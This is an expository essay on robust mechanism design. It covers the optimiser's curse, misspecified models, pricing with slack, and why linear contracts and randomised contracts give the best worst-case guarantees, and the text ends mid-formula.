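# Simple rules as robust choices when the designer's model is wrong

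## How a designer comes to exploit the errors in its own model

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules for other people to act under, such as a firm's pay contract, the format of a government's sale of radio licences, or an income tax schedule. Whoever chooses the rule is the designer. The designer cannot observe everything relevant, such as how hard a worker tries or how much a buyer would pay. It therefore models how people behave, works out how well each candidate rule would do in that model, and adopts the one that does best. The set of candidate rules is called the rule class.

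A designer's model is always somewhat wrong, and Carroll (2018), in *Design for Weakly Structured Environments*, doubts that adding parameters can fix this. Jury members, for example, know things from several sources and also know something about which sources to trust, and he thinks no parameterised model can capture all such complexities. A common response is to use simple rules, which have few parameters, can be stated briefly and produce results that participants can work out. Simple rules tend to be transparent, in that outsiders can read them, predict what they do and check that the designer followed them. Many economists also think they are safer when the model is wrong, but that is a separate claim and harder to establish.

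### The basic inequality

Call the rule class P. For each rule p in P, let W(p) be the welfare it truly produces (or the revenue, if revenue is what the designer cares about), and let M(p) be the welfare it produces in the model. Let e be the largest gap between M(p) and W(p), in either direction, over all the rules in P. The designer picks the rule with the highest modelled welfare, p̂. The rule it would have wanted is p\*, which has the highest true welfare in P. The designer's shortfall splits into three parts:

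W(p\*) − W(p̂) = [W(p\*) − M(p\*)] + [M(p\*) − M(p̂)] + [M(p̂) − W(p̂)]

The first and last brackets are each at most e. The middle bracket is zero or negative, because no rule in P has a higher modelled score than p̂. The shortfall is therefore at most 2e.

The brackets also show which errors do damage. If a model overstates the value of every rule by the same amount, e is large, but the designer still picks the best rule because the ranking is unchanged. Errors do harm when they are uneven, above all when the model overstates one rule more than its rivals. Choosing a rule because the model's errors raise its score is overfitting, and a designer can do it without any intent to cheat, simply by maximising.

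A smaller class can help because e is a maximum over P, so removing rules from P either lowers e or leaves it unchanged. But the guarantee covers only the shortfall from the best rule still in P. The shortfall from the best rule in a wider class also includes the true welfare lost by restricting the class, which can only grow or stay the same as P shrinks.

A seller with two goods and one buyer may need to offer infinitely many probabilistic bundles at different prices to maximise revenue. Carroll's essay cites a result of Hart and Nisan that selling the goods separately earns at least half of the maximum if the buyer's values for them are independent. Economists often object that half is not much. Carroll replies that it is a decent first step when nobody can compute the optimum. That seems fair, though a seller who could do better would still want to know how much revenue they lose by selling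 separately.

Voting offers a clearer case of a restriction that excludes a better rule. Designers often require honest reporting to be a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best for each participant whatever the others do. When voters differ in how strongly they care and the rule may use chance, essentially the only rule that meets this requirement is random dictatorship, in which a voter drawn by lot picks the outcome. Carroll (2018), in the survey *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, describes an alternative due to Börgers and Smith in which voters may look for a compromise, but any voter can veto it and return the decision to the lottery. Whatever a voter believes about the others, he expects to do at least as well as under random dictatorship, and for some beliefs he expects to do better.

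### Errors that more data remove, and errors that they do not

The gap between M and W has two sources. One is sampling error, which comes from estimating with finite data and shrinks as the data grow. The other is misspecification, an error in the model's form or assumptions that more data of the same kind will not correct.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example with no sampling error. A designer chooses the strength of a treatment, from 0 to 1. With convenient numbers, the true outcome rises in a straight line from 0 at no treatment to 100 at strength 0.9, then drops steeply back to 0 at full strength. The designer has unlimited, noiseless data spread evenly over all strengths, and fits a straight line that starts at zero. The best-fitting line has a slope of 95, so it predicts an outcome of 95 at full strength.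 The designer therefore chooses full strength, and the true outcome is 0. As the peak moves closer to 1, the line's average squared error over the data falls towards zero, so the model would pass a routine accuracy check, but the resulting choice is just as bad.

Restricting the designer's choice can repair the damage here, but only if the restriction is the right one. A designer who may not go above 0.9 picks 0.9 and gets 100. If the only options are no treatment and full treatment, the rule class is even simpler, but the designer picks full treatment and gets nothing. Choosing where to put the cap requires some knowledge of where the model is unreliable, which the designer cannot get from the fitted line. A simple rule is also different from a simple model, and in this example the model's extreme simplicity causes the trouble.

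Some errors look like misspecification for a long time, although enough data would remove them. Many statistical methods shrink uncertain coefficients towards zero to stabilise estimates. Bastani and colleagues consider an agency that places refugees in two towns but has sent almost all of them to the same one. A personal trait helps refugees find work equally in both towns, but with so few people in the other town, it is hard to tell from the data whether the trait helps only in the usual one. Shrinkage attributes part of the benefit to both towns and part to the usual town alone, and the designer then assigns people based on a difference that does not exist. Every new subsample produces the same split, so a designer who re-estimates the model as a check sees a stable gain and takes it for confirmation.

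### The optimiser's curse

Suppose the model has no systematic error, so each rule's estimated score is right on average. The winning rule's score still tends to be too high, because a rule usually comes first partly through luck in its estimate. If three rules are all truly worth zero, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate averages about 0.85. With thirty such rules, it averages about 2. In general, the expected value of the highest estimate is at least the highest true value, and the chosen rule cannot be worth more than that.

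James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some simulated figures that contained an error. In the corrected figures, the expected disappointment still shrinks as the true values of the options get further apart, because luck then has less effect on which option wins.

A designer can be disappointed even when no better choice was available. In the three-option example, it expects 0.85 and receives nothing, but the other options would have given it no more. The curse is primarily a reason to distrust the predicted benefit of an optimised rule. It is also a reason to distrust the choice itself when the options differ in true value and the errors are large enough to change their ranking, as in the treatment example.

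Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* and found 55 papers that estimate a model, use it to optimise a decision and report the improvement. In 53 of them, the researchers calculated the improvement using a model with the same structure as the one they had optimised against, and in 35 they used the very same model. Only five of the 53 used machine learning, and most relied on simple parametric models. Bastani and colleagues also built an artificial refugee-matching problem, calibrated to a published one, in which no assignment of refugees to cities can raise employment. When they applied the usual method to this problem, they still got estimated gains of about 60%, compared with the 22–75% that published studies of refugee matching claim. This does not prove that the published gains are false. One of the two groups whose work they criticised has since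 begun estimating its gains without a model of the missing outcomes, and Bastani and colleagues describe the preliminary results as promising.

One remedy is to choose from a smaller set of policies, which leaves fewer chances for a policy to look good by luck. Other remedies don't require simplifying anything, such as penalising policies that differ greatly from past practice, where there is little data.

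### A price with no room for error

The next example, from Carroll's survey, uses a rule that is already simple, a single posted price. A seller has one good, which costs nothing to provide, and believes that the buyer values it at 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. Under this belief, a price of 1 always sells and earns 1. A price of 2 sells two thirds of the time and earns 4/3 on average, while a price of 3 sells a third of the time and earns 1 on average, so the seller charges 2. If the middle value is actually below 2, by however little, a buyer with that value won't buy, and the seller's average revenue halves to 2/3.

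The seller gains by raising the price until some buyer is exactly indifferent between buying and leaving, so maximising profit moves the price to the point where a small error does the most harm. The same happens with a menu of many products, where a buyer may be nearly indifferent between the item meant for him and a very different one that earns the seller far less. Madarász and Prat (2017), in *Sellers with Misspecified Models*, show that in such cases even slight misspecification can cause large losses that do not vanish as the model improves.

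In their repair, the seller computes the optimal menu as if the model were true, then lowers each price by a fixed share, s, of the profit that the item would have earned. Let ε be the model's largest error in any buyer's value for any item. Suppose the model predicts that a buyer will take an item with profit π, but he takes one with profit π′ instead. In the model, he likes the predicted item at least as much as the other at the original prices, so he can actually prefer the other by at most 2ε. The rebate makes the predicted item cheaper by an extra s(π − π′). He therefore switches only if s(π − π′) is at most 2ε, so the switch costs the seller at most 2ε/s in profit. The rebate itself costs at most sΠ, where Π is the highest profit on any item. The total, sΠ + 2ε/s, is smallest when s = √(2ε/Π), and both the rebate and the loss from switching are then of the order of √ε.

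With an error of 0.01 in the one-good example, the formula gives a rebate of 10% and a price of 1.8. The seller earns 1.2 whether the middle value is 2 or 1.99. Cutting the price to 1.99 would have been enough in this example, because the buyer's only alternative is to leave. The larger rebate protects the seller on menus where the buyer can also switch between items.

An earlier draft, *Screening with an Approximate Type Space* (Madarász and Prat, 2010), also proves a converse. Any scheme that starts from the model's optimal menu and adjusts the prices without some such sharing of profit fails to make the loss vanish as the model approaches the truth. Acting as though the model were correct is one such scheme. To use the repair, the seller must be able to put an upper limit on the model's error. The repair leaves the menu the same length. Slack in the prices protects the seller, and a designer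 can add slack to a complicated rule as well as to a simple one.

### A side bet that takes everything

Carroll's other example does favour simplicity. Two risk-neutral buyers compete for one object. With probability 1/2 their values are independent draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and with probability 1/2 they share a single value drawn from the same distribution. Each knows only his own value. In a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, the seller would earn 5/12 on average.

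The seller can do much better in the model. It asks both buyers to report their values and sells to the one who reports the higher value, at the price he reported. It also requires each buyer to accept a side bet: he pays the seller 1 if the two reports differ and receives 1 if they match. The bet is fair for an honest buyer, since the reports match half the time. A buyer who understates his value can never match an honest rival, so he is certain to lose 1, which is more than he could save on the price. Both buyers therefore report honestly, the seller collects the winner's full value, and average revenue rises to 7/12, the most the seller could collect. Economists usually credit the construction to Crémer and McLean, who published it in 1988, although Myerson had noted the possibility in 1981.

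If the true chance of equal values is instead 45%, an honest buyer loses 0.10 on average from the bet and gains nothing from the object, because he pays its full value. He does better not to take part, so the seller earns nothing, while the second-price auction would still bring in about 0.41. The scheme works only if buyers share the seller's exact probabilities and do not mind risk, and if "equal" values are exactly equal. As Carroll points out, none of its inventors proposed it for practical use. They meant it as a comment on the models, which lead to absurd advice unless the modeller assumes independent values or limits the rules that the seller may use.

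### Three standards for a rule under uncertainty

Ruling out side bets by hand is unsatisfying, and much recent theory instead changes the designer's objective. The designer specifies an uncertainty set, which contains the environments it considers possible, without assigning them probabilities. A rule's worst-case guarantee is its lowest payoff across that set, and a maxmin rule maximises this guarantee. A designer can instead minimise the largest regret across the set, where regret is the difference between a rule's payoff in an environment and the payoff of the best rule for that environment.

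The two standards can disagree even about a single price. Take the seller from before, and suppose the middle buyer's value might be either 1.2 or 2.5:

| Price | Revenue if the value is 1.2 | Revenue if the value is 2.5 | Worst-case guarantee | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2.5 | 0.83 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

Prices of 1 and 3 are equally good and best under the worst-case standard, while 2.5 is best under the regret standard. Which price is "robust" depends on whether the seller wants protection from a low income or from a large missed opportunity.

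In the side-bet case, the worst-case standard partly justifies restricting the seller to auctions in which honest bidding is a dominant strategy. Chung and Ely, whose result Carroll reports, assume the seller knows how values are distributed but not what buyers believe about each other. Under a regularity condition on the distribution, no auction has a higher guarantee than the best dominant-strategy auction. The result can fail without that condition. In their counterexample, for any assumption the seller makes about buyers' beliefs, some side-betting scheme earns more.

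Local robustness is a more modest aim. The designer roughly trusts a benchmark model and wants a rule that still performs well when the truth is close to it, as with the rebate. Sometimes a small adjustment is enough, but in other cases no adjustment works. Moore and Repullo devised a sale contract in which a buyer reports the quality of a good that no court can verify, and the seller may challenge a low report, which triggers a large fine for the buyer. The contract works if both parties see the quality perfectly. But if each has even a tiny chance of misperceiving it, a seller who meets a surprising report no longer knows which of them is mistaken, so he hesitates to challenge and the buyer loses the reason to be honest. Aghion and colleagues later proved that no multi-stage contract can secure the intended outcome once the parties may be even slightly unsure of the facts.

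Critics of worst-case models often object that nobody really plans for the worst conceivable case. Carroll answers that hardly anybody has a full set of probabilities either, and that the worst-case standard is mainly a way to study the properties of a rule. This is a persuasive defence of the theory, but it is less useful to a designer with a decision to make, because somebody has to choose which environments to consider, and the guarantee depends on that choice.

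### The Wilson doctrine, and whether robust means simple

Economists often call the preference for undemanding rules the "Wilson doctrine", after the game theorist Robert Wilson. It usually means preferring detail-free rules, whose terms do not depend on estimates of beliefs or probability distributions. A second-price auction without a minimum price is detail-free, while the side bet is an extreme example of a rule that depends on such estimates.

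The doctrine's attribution to Wilson is doubtful. Papers that invoke it tend to quote his 1987 chapter *Game-theoretic analyses of trading processes*, which covers bargaining and whether familiar formats such as double auctions are efficient across a wide range of environments. In the quoted passage, Wilson asks theorists to rely less on common knowledge, meaning facts that everybody knows, knows that everybody else knows, and so on. Carroll notes that this advice about how to analyse a trading rule is logically distinct from a demand that the rule contain no estimates. Wilson comes closer to that demand in a 1985 article, where he praises the double auction for not depending on traders' probability assessments. He told Carroll that he agrees with the doctrine in spirit but is surprised to get the credit.

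Carroll also warns in his survey against treating robustness, detail-freeness and simplicity as one property, since he finds no necessary logical relation between robustness and the other two. Worst-case problems can have very complicated solutions. For example, Brooks and Du derived the auction with the best guarantee when the designer doesn't know what information bidders have about a common value, and its payments follow rather involved formulas. Lawyers likewise make software licences robust by listing one contingency after another. Conversely, some rules that look simple on paper work only if all participants share the same prior beliefs. Carroll suspects that the many papers in which the robust rule is simple reflect publication bias, since theorists value results that readers can understand. If he is right, robustness and simplicity go together less often than the theoretical literature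 suggests, and the number of such theorems is weak evidence for simple rules in general.

The inequality does not settle the matter either. It favours restricting the choice to simple rules when the model's worst errors concern complicated rules and some simple rule performs nearly as well as the best rule. A designer who relies on this restriction is betting that both conditions hold. It remains open whether they hold for a sales agent's commission, a spectrum auction, an electricity tariff, an interest-rate rule or an income tax, and, where they do, whether the rule that outsiders can most easily inspect also leads to the smallest loss when the model is wrong.

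## A contract that pays a fixed share of output

A company that pays a sales agent on commission is using a linear contract, which gives the agent a constant fraction of whatever he brings in. Such contracts are common, although textbook models usually recommend more complicated ones. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, offers an explanation using a model in which the designer knows only some of the things the agent can do. In this model, no other contract guarantees the designer more in the worst case than the best linear one.

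### One known action and many unknown ones

Economists call the designer of a contract the principal. She sees only the output, not what the agent does, so his pay can depend only on output. An action consists of a cost to the agent and a probability for each level of output. The lowest possible output is zero. The principal knows some of the actions the agent can take. He may have others, but she has no idea what they are or how likely they are. Her uncertainty set therefore contains every environment in which the agent has the known actions, with or without others.

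Both parties are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about how much money they get on average. The agent's costs can't be negative, and neither can his pay, a restriction on pay called limited liability. He picks the action that leaves him best off and breaks ties in the principal's favor.

Suppose the principal knows of one action, which yields an output of 4 and costs the agent 1. If she believes his only alternative is to do nothing, she should pay him barely more than his cost. Say she pays 1.01 if output is exactly 4 and nothing otherwise. The agent takes the known action and gains 0.01, and the principal keeps 2.99.

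Suppose the agent also has a shortcut that costs him nothing and yields an output of 4 one time in a hundred, and 0 otherwise. It pays him 0.0101 on average, slightly more than he gains from the known action, so he takes it. The principal now earns about 0.03 on average. As the bonus approaches 1, her guarantee approaches zero. She has made the same mistake as the seller who raises a price until some buyer is indifferent.

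If the principal instead offers half of output, the known action pays the agent 2, or 1 after his cost, and she earns 2. He would now choose a free shortcut only if it paid him at least 1 on average, so its average output must be at least 2, and the principal keeps half of that. In the worst case, the shortcut yields barely more than 2 on average, and she earns about 1.

### The best share

The same reasoning works for any share α and any known action with expected output μ and cost c, as long as the agent's expected payoff from that action under the contract, αμ − c, is positive.

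1. Extra actions cannot make the agent worse off, so whatever he does, he ends up with at least αμ − c.
2. His costs are not negative, so his expected pay is also at least αμ − c.
3. For every unit that the principal pays him, she keeps (1 − α)/α.
4. Her expected earnings are therefore at least (αμ − c)(1 − α)/α.

She cannot count on more than this, because the agent may have a free action whose expected pay only just exceeds αμ − c. The guarantee multiplies out to μ + c − (αμ + c/α). The product of the two terms in brackets is cμ for any share, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This gives a share of √(c/μ) and a guarantee of (√μ − √c)². If μ = 4 and c = 1, the best share is one half and the guarantee is 1. If the principal knows several actions, she computes √μ − √c for each and bases the share on the action with the largest difference.

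| Contract | Earnings if the known action is the only one | Worst-case guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 for an output of exactly 4 | 2.99 | 0.03 |
| 25.25% of output | 2.99 | 0.03 |
| 2 for an output of exactly 4 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% of output | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 75% of output | 1.00 | 0.67 |

In this example, the protection comes entirely from the size of the share the principal pays. A share of 25.25% is as simple as a share of one half and as easy for an outsider to check, but it guarantees her almost nothing. A principal who trusted her model would choose roughly this share if she were limited to linear contracts. Carroll warns that economists cannot cite his theorem to justify assuming full knowledge of the environment and then allowing only linear contracts to keep the mathematics manageable.

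### Why no other contract guarantees more

The bonus of 2 does as well as the half share, and Carroll proves that no other contract does better, as long as the principal does not choose her contract by lottery. The shorter of his two proofs, which he credits to Lucas Maestri, turns any contract into a linear one with at least as high a guarantee.

Under any contract w with a positive guarantee, an agent who had only the known actions would choose one of them, with expected output m and expected pay p. The linear contract with share α = p/m gives him the same expected pay for that action as w.

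Next, take any environment, and suppose that under the linear contract the agent chooses an action with expected output x and cost k. If x is at least m, the principal earns (1 − α)x, which is at least m − p. The principal would earn m − p under w if the known actions were the only ones, so m − p is at least w's guarantee.

If x is less than m, there is another environment in which w does no better. It adds one new action to the known ones, also with cost k. With probability x/m the new action produces whatever the known action would have produced, and otherwise it produces nothing, so its expected output is x. For this action, w pays the agent at least (x/m)p, which equals αx. He nets at least αx − k, as much as he got under the linear contract. This is more than any known action offers him under w, so he takes the new one. (If the two were equal, he would have been willing to take the known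 action under the linear contract, and the principal would have earned m − p.) The principal then earns at most (x/m)(m − p), which equals (1 − α)x, the same as under the linear contract. So for every environment that is bad for the linear contract, there is one that is at least as bad for w.

This recipe converts the bonus of 1.01 into the 25.25% share in the table. The bonus guarantees as much as the share only because the known action always yields 4, so payments at other levels of output don't affect an agent who takes it. If the action instead yielded 3 or 5 with equal probability, the best bonus paid only for an output of 5 would be about 3.16. It would guarantee the principal about 0.34, while the half share would still guarantee 1. Carroll shows that only linear contracts are optimal when every costly known action has some chance of producing every level of output.

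His main proof is geometric. He plots pay against output and finds the point that represents the worst case for w, which lies on the edge of the region of possible average output and pay. A straight line that touches the region there never pays the agent less than w does, and it preserves the principal's guarantee. If the line gives positive pay at zero output, the principal can subtract that amount from pay at every output level without changing what the agent does. This proof is longer but also works when the principal observes several things besides output.

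### Errors in what the principal thinks she knows

The principal computes the half share from the known action, and the theorem's guarantee does not hold if she is wrong about that action. Suppose the action actually costs the agent 2.1. The contract would pay him only 2 for taking it, so he does nothing and the principal gets nothing, although the action would have created a surplus of 1.9.

Smaller errors do less damage. If the true cost is 1.5, an agent with no other action still takes the known one, and the principal still earns 2, although her guarantee falls to 0.5. The bonus of 1.01 fails once the cost exceeds 1.01. The half share therefore also tolerates some error in the cost, but Carroll's formula is not designed to control how much.

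A principal who doubts her cost estimate can include other possible costs in the uncertainty set. Carroll's theorem still holds when she is unsure which of several minimal sets of actions the agent has. If the cost could be 1 or 2.1, the best contract is still linear, but the agent's share rises from 50% to 72% and the principal's guarantee falls to about 0.30. If the cost turns out to be 1 and the agent has no unknown actions, she earns 1.10, compared with 2 under the 50% share.

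A cheaper precaution is to offer a slightly larger share than seems necessary. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) explains that a principal who slightly exceeds the best share loses only about the extra amount paid, but may lose the agent's effort altogether by offering too little. In the example, a 53% share is enough to induce effort that costs the agent 2.1, and it earns the principal 1.88 if the agent has no shortcut.

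This asymmetry also makes a good share easier to find by trial and error. The survey reports bounds by Zhu and colleagues for a principal who offers one contract after another and learns from the results. They bound her average shortfall from the best contract of the same kind. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, then ignoring constants, her shortfall after a million rounds is on the order of 0.01 with linear contracts, compared with at least on the order of 0.3 in the hardest cases with unrestricted contracts over ten possible outputs. However, a principal who quickly learns the best share may still earn much less than she would with the best nonlinear contract.

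Other assumptions matter as much as the known actions:

- **Limited liability.** If the agent could pay the principal, she could sell him the whole output for a fixed price of 3. He would just break even with the known action, and she would earn 3 in every environment.
- **No theft.** If the agent might be able to take all the output for himself, no contract guarantees the principal anything.
- **Risk neutrality.** If either party dislikes risk, and the principal knows both parties' utility functions, the best contract is a straight line in utilities rather than in money.
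- **A wide range of unknown actions.** The proof needs the agent to have possible shortcuts that differ greatly from the known actions. If he could only have actions close to the known ones, the theorem could fail.

The possibility that an unknown action could produce a lot for free may seem unrealistic. Carroll therefore considers a principal who knows a lower limit on the cost of any given expected output, and linear contracts remain optimal. But if she also knows how this limit depends on the variance of output, the best contract may be more complicated, with a term in the square of output.

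Caution can also lead the principal to give up a better action she knows about. Suppose the agent can also produce 9 at a cost of 5. A principal who trusts her model pays just over 5 for an output of 9 and earns nearly 4. Under the worst-case standard, she still offers half of output, because √9 − √5 is smaller than √4 − √1. The agent then chooses the action that yields 4, and she earns 2.

### Other routes to linear contracts

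Economists had tried to explain linear contracts long before 2015. Carroll describes a 1978 model by Leonid Hurwicz and Leonard Shapiro in which the principal maximises the worst-case ratio of her profit to the largest possible surplus. They assumed quadratic costs of effort and found that a linear contract was best. In a 1987 model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, output drifts randomly over time and the agent controls the direction of the drift. The principal could make pay depend on the whole path of output, yet the best contract makes pay a linear function of final output.

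Holmström and Milgrom suspected that linear contracts are popular because they are robust, but thought this point could not be made "effectively in any traditional Bayesian model", meaning one that assigns probabilities to everything unknown. Carroll attributes their own result to the agent's attitude to risk rather than to robustness. That attitude doesn't change as the agent gets richer, so the best incentive at each moment is the same whatever has happened so far.

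Constant incentives are useful when the agent sees some good or bad luck before choosing his effort. Carroll and Meng (2016), in *Robust Contracting with Additive Noise*, study a principal who knows only that this luck averages zero and cannot be worse than some limit. A linear contract induces the same effort whatever the luck, and therefore yields the same expected profit under every distribution she considers possible. But a contract that pays nothing up to a threshold, and a fixed rate above it, induces constant effort more cheaply. If an effort of x costs x²/2, their formulas imply that the best contract of this kind guarantees exactly twice as much expected profit as the best linear one. Their result requires that good luck have no upper limit. If it has one, the best contract no longer induces constant effort.

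In *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018) instead assume that the principal knows every action, its cost and its expected output, but not how output varies around that expectation. Linear contracts again have the highest guarantee. Zuo (2026) gives a short proof in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*. If every action yields either zero or the largest possible output, only a contract's payments at these two levels matter, so a straight line between them earns the principal as much as the original contract. The line earns her the same amount under any other distributions with the same expected outputs, because expected pay along a line depends only on expected output. The original contract therefore cannot guarantee more than the line. The principal can then subtract anything the line pays for zero output, which makes the contract linear.

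Both kinds of ignorance lead to a linear contract, but the right share depends on which part of her model the principal doubts. If she is sure that the agent can only do nothing or take an action that costs him 1 and produces 4 on average, paying him just over 25% of output earns her nearly 3 in every environment she considers possible. If he may have other actions, the same share guarantees her almost nothing, and she should pay him half.

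Dütting and colleagues also calculate how much the principal loses by using a linear contract when she knows everything. In one example, the agent can produce 1 for free or 3 at a cost of 4/3. The best contract pays 4/3 for an output of 3 and nothing for an output of 1, so the principal earns 5/3. A linear contract also rewards the output that the agent would produce anyway, so the principal must give up two thirds of output to induce effort, and she earns 1. With n actions, the best contract can earn up to n times as much as the best linear one. The gap is large only when there are many actions and both their costs and their expected outputs are widely spread.

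The optimal contracts in these comparisons can be strange. In another of their examples, the agent gets about 3.93 for an output of 5, about 2.04 for 5.1 and nothing for 5.2. A sales agent on such a contract would gain by hiding or cancelling orders, which the model does not allow for. A linear contract removes this incentive, but so does any contract in which pay never falls as output rises.

Zuo extends the result to agents with several tasks. If the principal knows the average measured result of each combination of efforts, the best contract pays a separate fixed rate on each measure. The proof replaces the straight line with a plane that touches the highest average pay the agent could get for each combination of efforts. When several principals share one agent, switching to straight-line contracts can raise every principal's guarantee. In teams, any contract that isn't straight-line leads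 all the agents to make no effort. This result depends on Zuo's assumption that the agents are also unsure how output varies and are extremely cautious about it.

### When a supervisor stands in between

Many principals contract with an organisation rather than a person. Walton and Carroll (2022), in *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, show that linear contracts are optimal when the organisation's possible responses to a contract meet two conditions. Under the first, richness, an organisation that might respond to a given contract with one pattern of output might also respond with any other pattern that has the same average and pays the organisation more.

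Their other condition, responsiveness, compares two contracts. Suppose the new contract pays at least as much as the old one for everything the organisation might have done under the old one, and no more for something it would not have done. Responsiveness says the organisation still won't do that thing. They also prove a partial converse. If responsiveness fails among contracts that might be worth using, then for some way of valuing output, a nonlinear contract beats every linear one.

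The same analysis applies to a principal who pays a supervisor, who in turn pays an agent. Linear contracts remain optimal if the supervisor knows everything the agent can do, or if she is uncertain but may know more than the principal. They may not be optimal if she is known to be exactly as ignorant as the principal and plans for the worst.

In their example, the agent can produce 105 at a cost of 50, or 75 at a cost of 32. The best linear contract gives the supervisor two thirds of output, which is 70 for the larger job and 50 for the smaller one. By Carroll's formula, the supervisor compares √70 − √50 with √50 − √32. The second is larger, so the supervisor finds the smaller job safer and sets the agent's incentives for that job. The principal's guarantee is 5. If the principal instead pays the supervisor 70 for an output of 105 and nothing for any other output, the supervisor has to aim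 for the larger job and offers the agent a bigger part of that payment. This raises the principal's guarantee to about 5.42.

The gain is only about 8%, in an example designed to produce a gain. But the nonlinear contract is also very simple, and anyone could check it. Which of the two transparent contracts the principal should choose depends on what the supervisor knows, and an outsider cannot learn that by reading either contract.

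### Assigning probabilities instead

Holmström and Milgrom doubted that a model with probabilities could explain linear contracts. *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts* (Alon, Dütting and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a model can partly explain them. In the paper, the principal knows every action the agent can take and how output varies under each. She does not know the agent's cost per unit of effort, but she knows the distribution it is drawn from. If this cost is uncertain enough, the best linear contract earns at least a fixed fraction of the highest possible expected surplus, and therefore at least that fraction of what any contract could earn. The paper calls this "near-optimal", though the fraction may be well below one.

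A linear contract can do badly even when the possible costs are widely spread. Suppose the cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 100, but only agents with costs barely above 1 are worth employing. The principal then effectively knows the cost of any agent who matters to her. When she knows the cost exactly, the best contract can beat the best linear one by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of actions. Alon and colleagues show that this factor never grows faster than that in their model, so linear contracts do reasonably well when there are few actions.

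Adding uncertainty to a model does not always make a linear contract look better, because the kind of uncertainty matters. Castiglioni and colleagues study agents who differ both in their costs and in the output that each action tends to produce. With such agents, the factor by which linear contracts fall short can grow at least in proportion to the number of types of agent, even with only two actions.

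### Whether anyone plans for the worst case

Carroll defends the worst-case standard as a way to study rules, but that by itself does not explain why employers so often pay commissions, since they have probably never worked out a worst case. He suggests that employers, like economists, cannot write down everything an agent might do, so they may settle for a contract that does reasonably well across a range of rough models. A linear contract lets them do this with very little knowledge, and by the theorem no other form offers a better guarantee. Walton and Carroll acknowledge that their example with the equally ignorant supervisor assumes more than this, because the supervisor must actually follow the worst-case rule.

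The worst cases can be plausible. Carroll shows that every guarantee stays the same if the principal considers only environments with at most one unknown action. For the half share, the worst case is an agent who finds an effortless way to do half the job.

Whether the half share is the better choice depends on which shortcuts are likely. Suppose the only possible shortcut is the free action that yields 4 one time in a hundred. The bonus of 1.01 earns 2.99 if the agent lacks the shortcut and 0.03 if he has it. The half share earns 2 either way, because under it he prefers the known action to the shortcut. On average, the half share is better only if the chance that he has the shortcut is above about one third.

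If the possible shortcut is instead a free action that yields slightly more than 2, the bonus is better however likely the shortcut is. The bonus pays nothing for an output of 2, so the agent sticks with the known action and the principal earns 2.99, compared with about 1 from the half share. The higher guarantee is most useful to a principal who cannot tell which of these shortcuts to expect.

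## When the safest contract or price is a lottery

Carroll's theorem about the half share covers a principal who picks a single contract. She can guarantee herself more by choosing the contract at random, and a seller can likewise gain by choosing a price at random. The pricing case is easier to follow.

### A random price

A seller has one good, which costs nothing to provide, and knows only that the buyer's value lies between 0 and 1. The worst-case standard can't rank the seller's options, because the buyer may value the good at 0. Worst-case revenue is therefore 0 at every price, the same as from refusing to sell.

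Regret is a more useful criterion. If the seller charges p and the buyer's value is just below p, the seller loses a sale that could have earned almost p, so its regret is almost p. If the buyer's value is 1, the seller earns p instead of 1, so its regret is 1 − p. A price of 1/2 minimizes the larger of these two regrets, which is then 1/2.

The seller can instead draw the price p at random between 1/e, about 0.37, and 1, with density 1/p. A buyer with value v in this range buys if the price is at most v. The average revenue from him is the integral of p times 1/p, which is 1, over prices from 1/e to v. The seller therefore earns v − 1/e on average, and its regret is 1/e whatever v is. A buyer with a value below 1/e never buys, so the regret is his value, which is less than 1/e. Randomizing the price thus lowers the maximum regret from 0.5 to about 0.37.

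No other way of pricing has a lower maximum regret. Suppose that, for every x between 1/e and 1, the chance that the buyer's value is at least x is 1/(ex). Any price in this range then earns 1/e on average, and no price outside it earns more. The buyer's average value is 2/e, so the seller's average regret is at least 1/e, and its maximum regret must be at least as high. Dirk Bergemann and Karl Schlag analysed pricing by this standard in 2008.

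### Mixing two shares

In the contract example, where the agent can produce 4 at a cost of 1, the best single contract pays him half of output and guarantees the principal 1. Kambhampati (2022) shows in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* that the principal can guarantee more by choosing at random between this share and a slightly lower one.

Suppose the principal offers the agent a 50% or 40% share with equal probability, and he learns which before he acts. The worst case would be a free action that yields barely more than 2 if she always offered 50%, and barely more than 1.5 if she always offered 40%. An agent who has both free actions never uses the one that yields less. If he has only that one, he takes the known action whenever he is offered 50%, which is much better for the principal. The worst case for the mixture is therefore an agent who produces about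 2 under either share. The principal keeps 55% of that on average, so her guarantee is 1.1.

By randomizing over contracts, the principal can pay the agent less while the worst-case output stays the same. Kambhampati proves that some lottery over contracts guarantees the principal more than any single contract whenever a best linear contract gives the agent a positive share of output. He extends the result to agents who dislike risk. Like Carroll's theorem, the result depends on limited liability.

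### The best lottery over contracts

Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, find the best lottery over contracts. They first show that the agent need only receive linear contracts. The principal can replace each contract in any lottery over finitely many contracts with a linear one, keeping the same probabilities, without lowering the guarantee.

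This is harder to prove than Carroll's theorem, because an action that hurts the principal under one contract is also available under the others, so changing one contract can affect what the agent does under another. The proof replaces the contracts one at a time, in an order that limits these effects. Such an order exists because, in a worst case, the agent's temptations to switch actions need not form a cycle. Suppose, for example, that two contracts are equally likely, and under each the agent would prefer the action meant for the other. Swapping the two actions would make him better off without changing the total surplus. The principal would then be worse off, so the original case was not the worst.

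The remaining question is how likely each share should be. Let U(a) be the most that the agent can get from his known actions when his share is a. The highest possible guarantee is the maximum of

U(a) / (−ln(1 − a))

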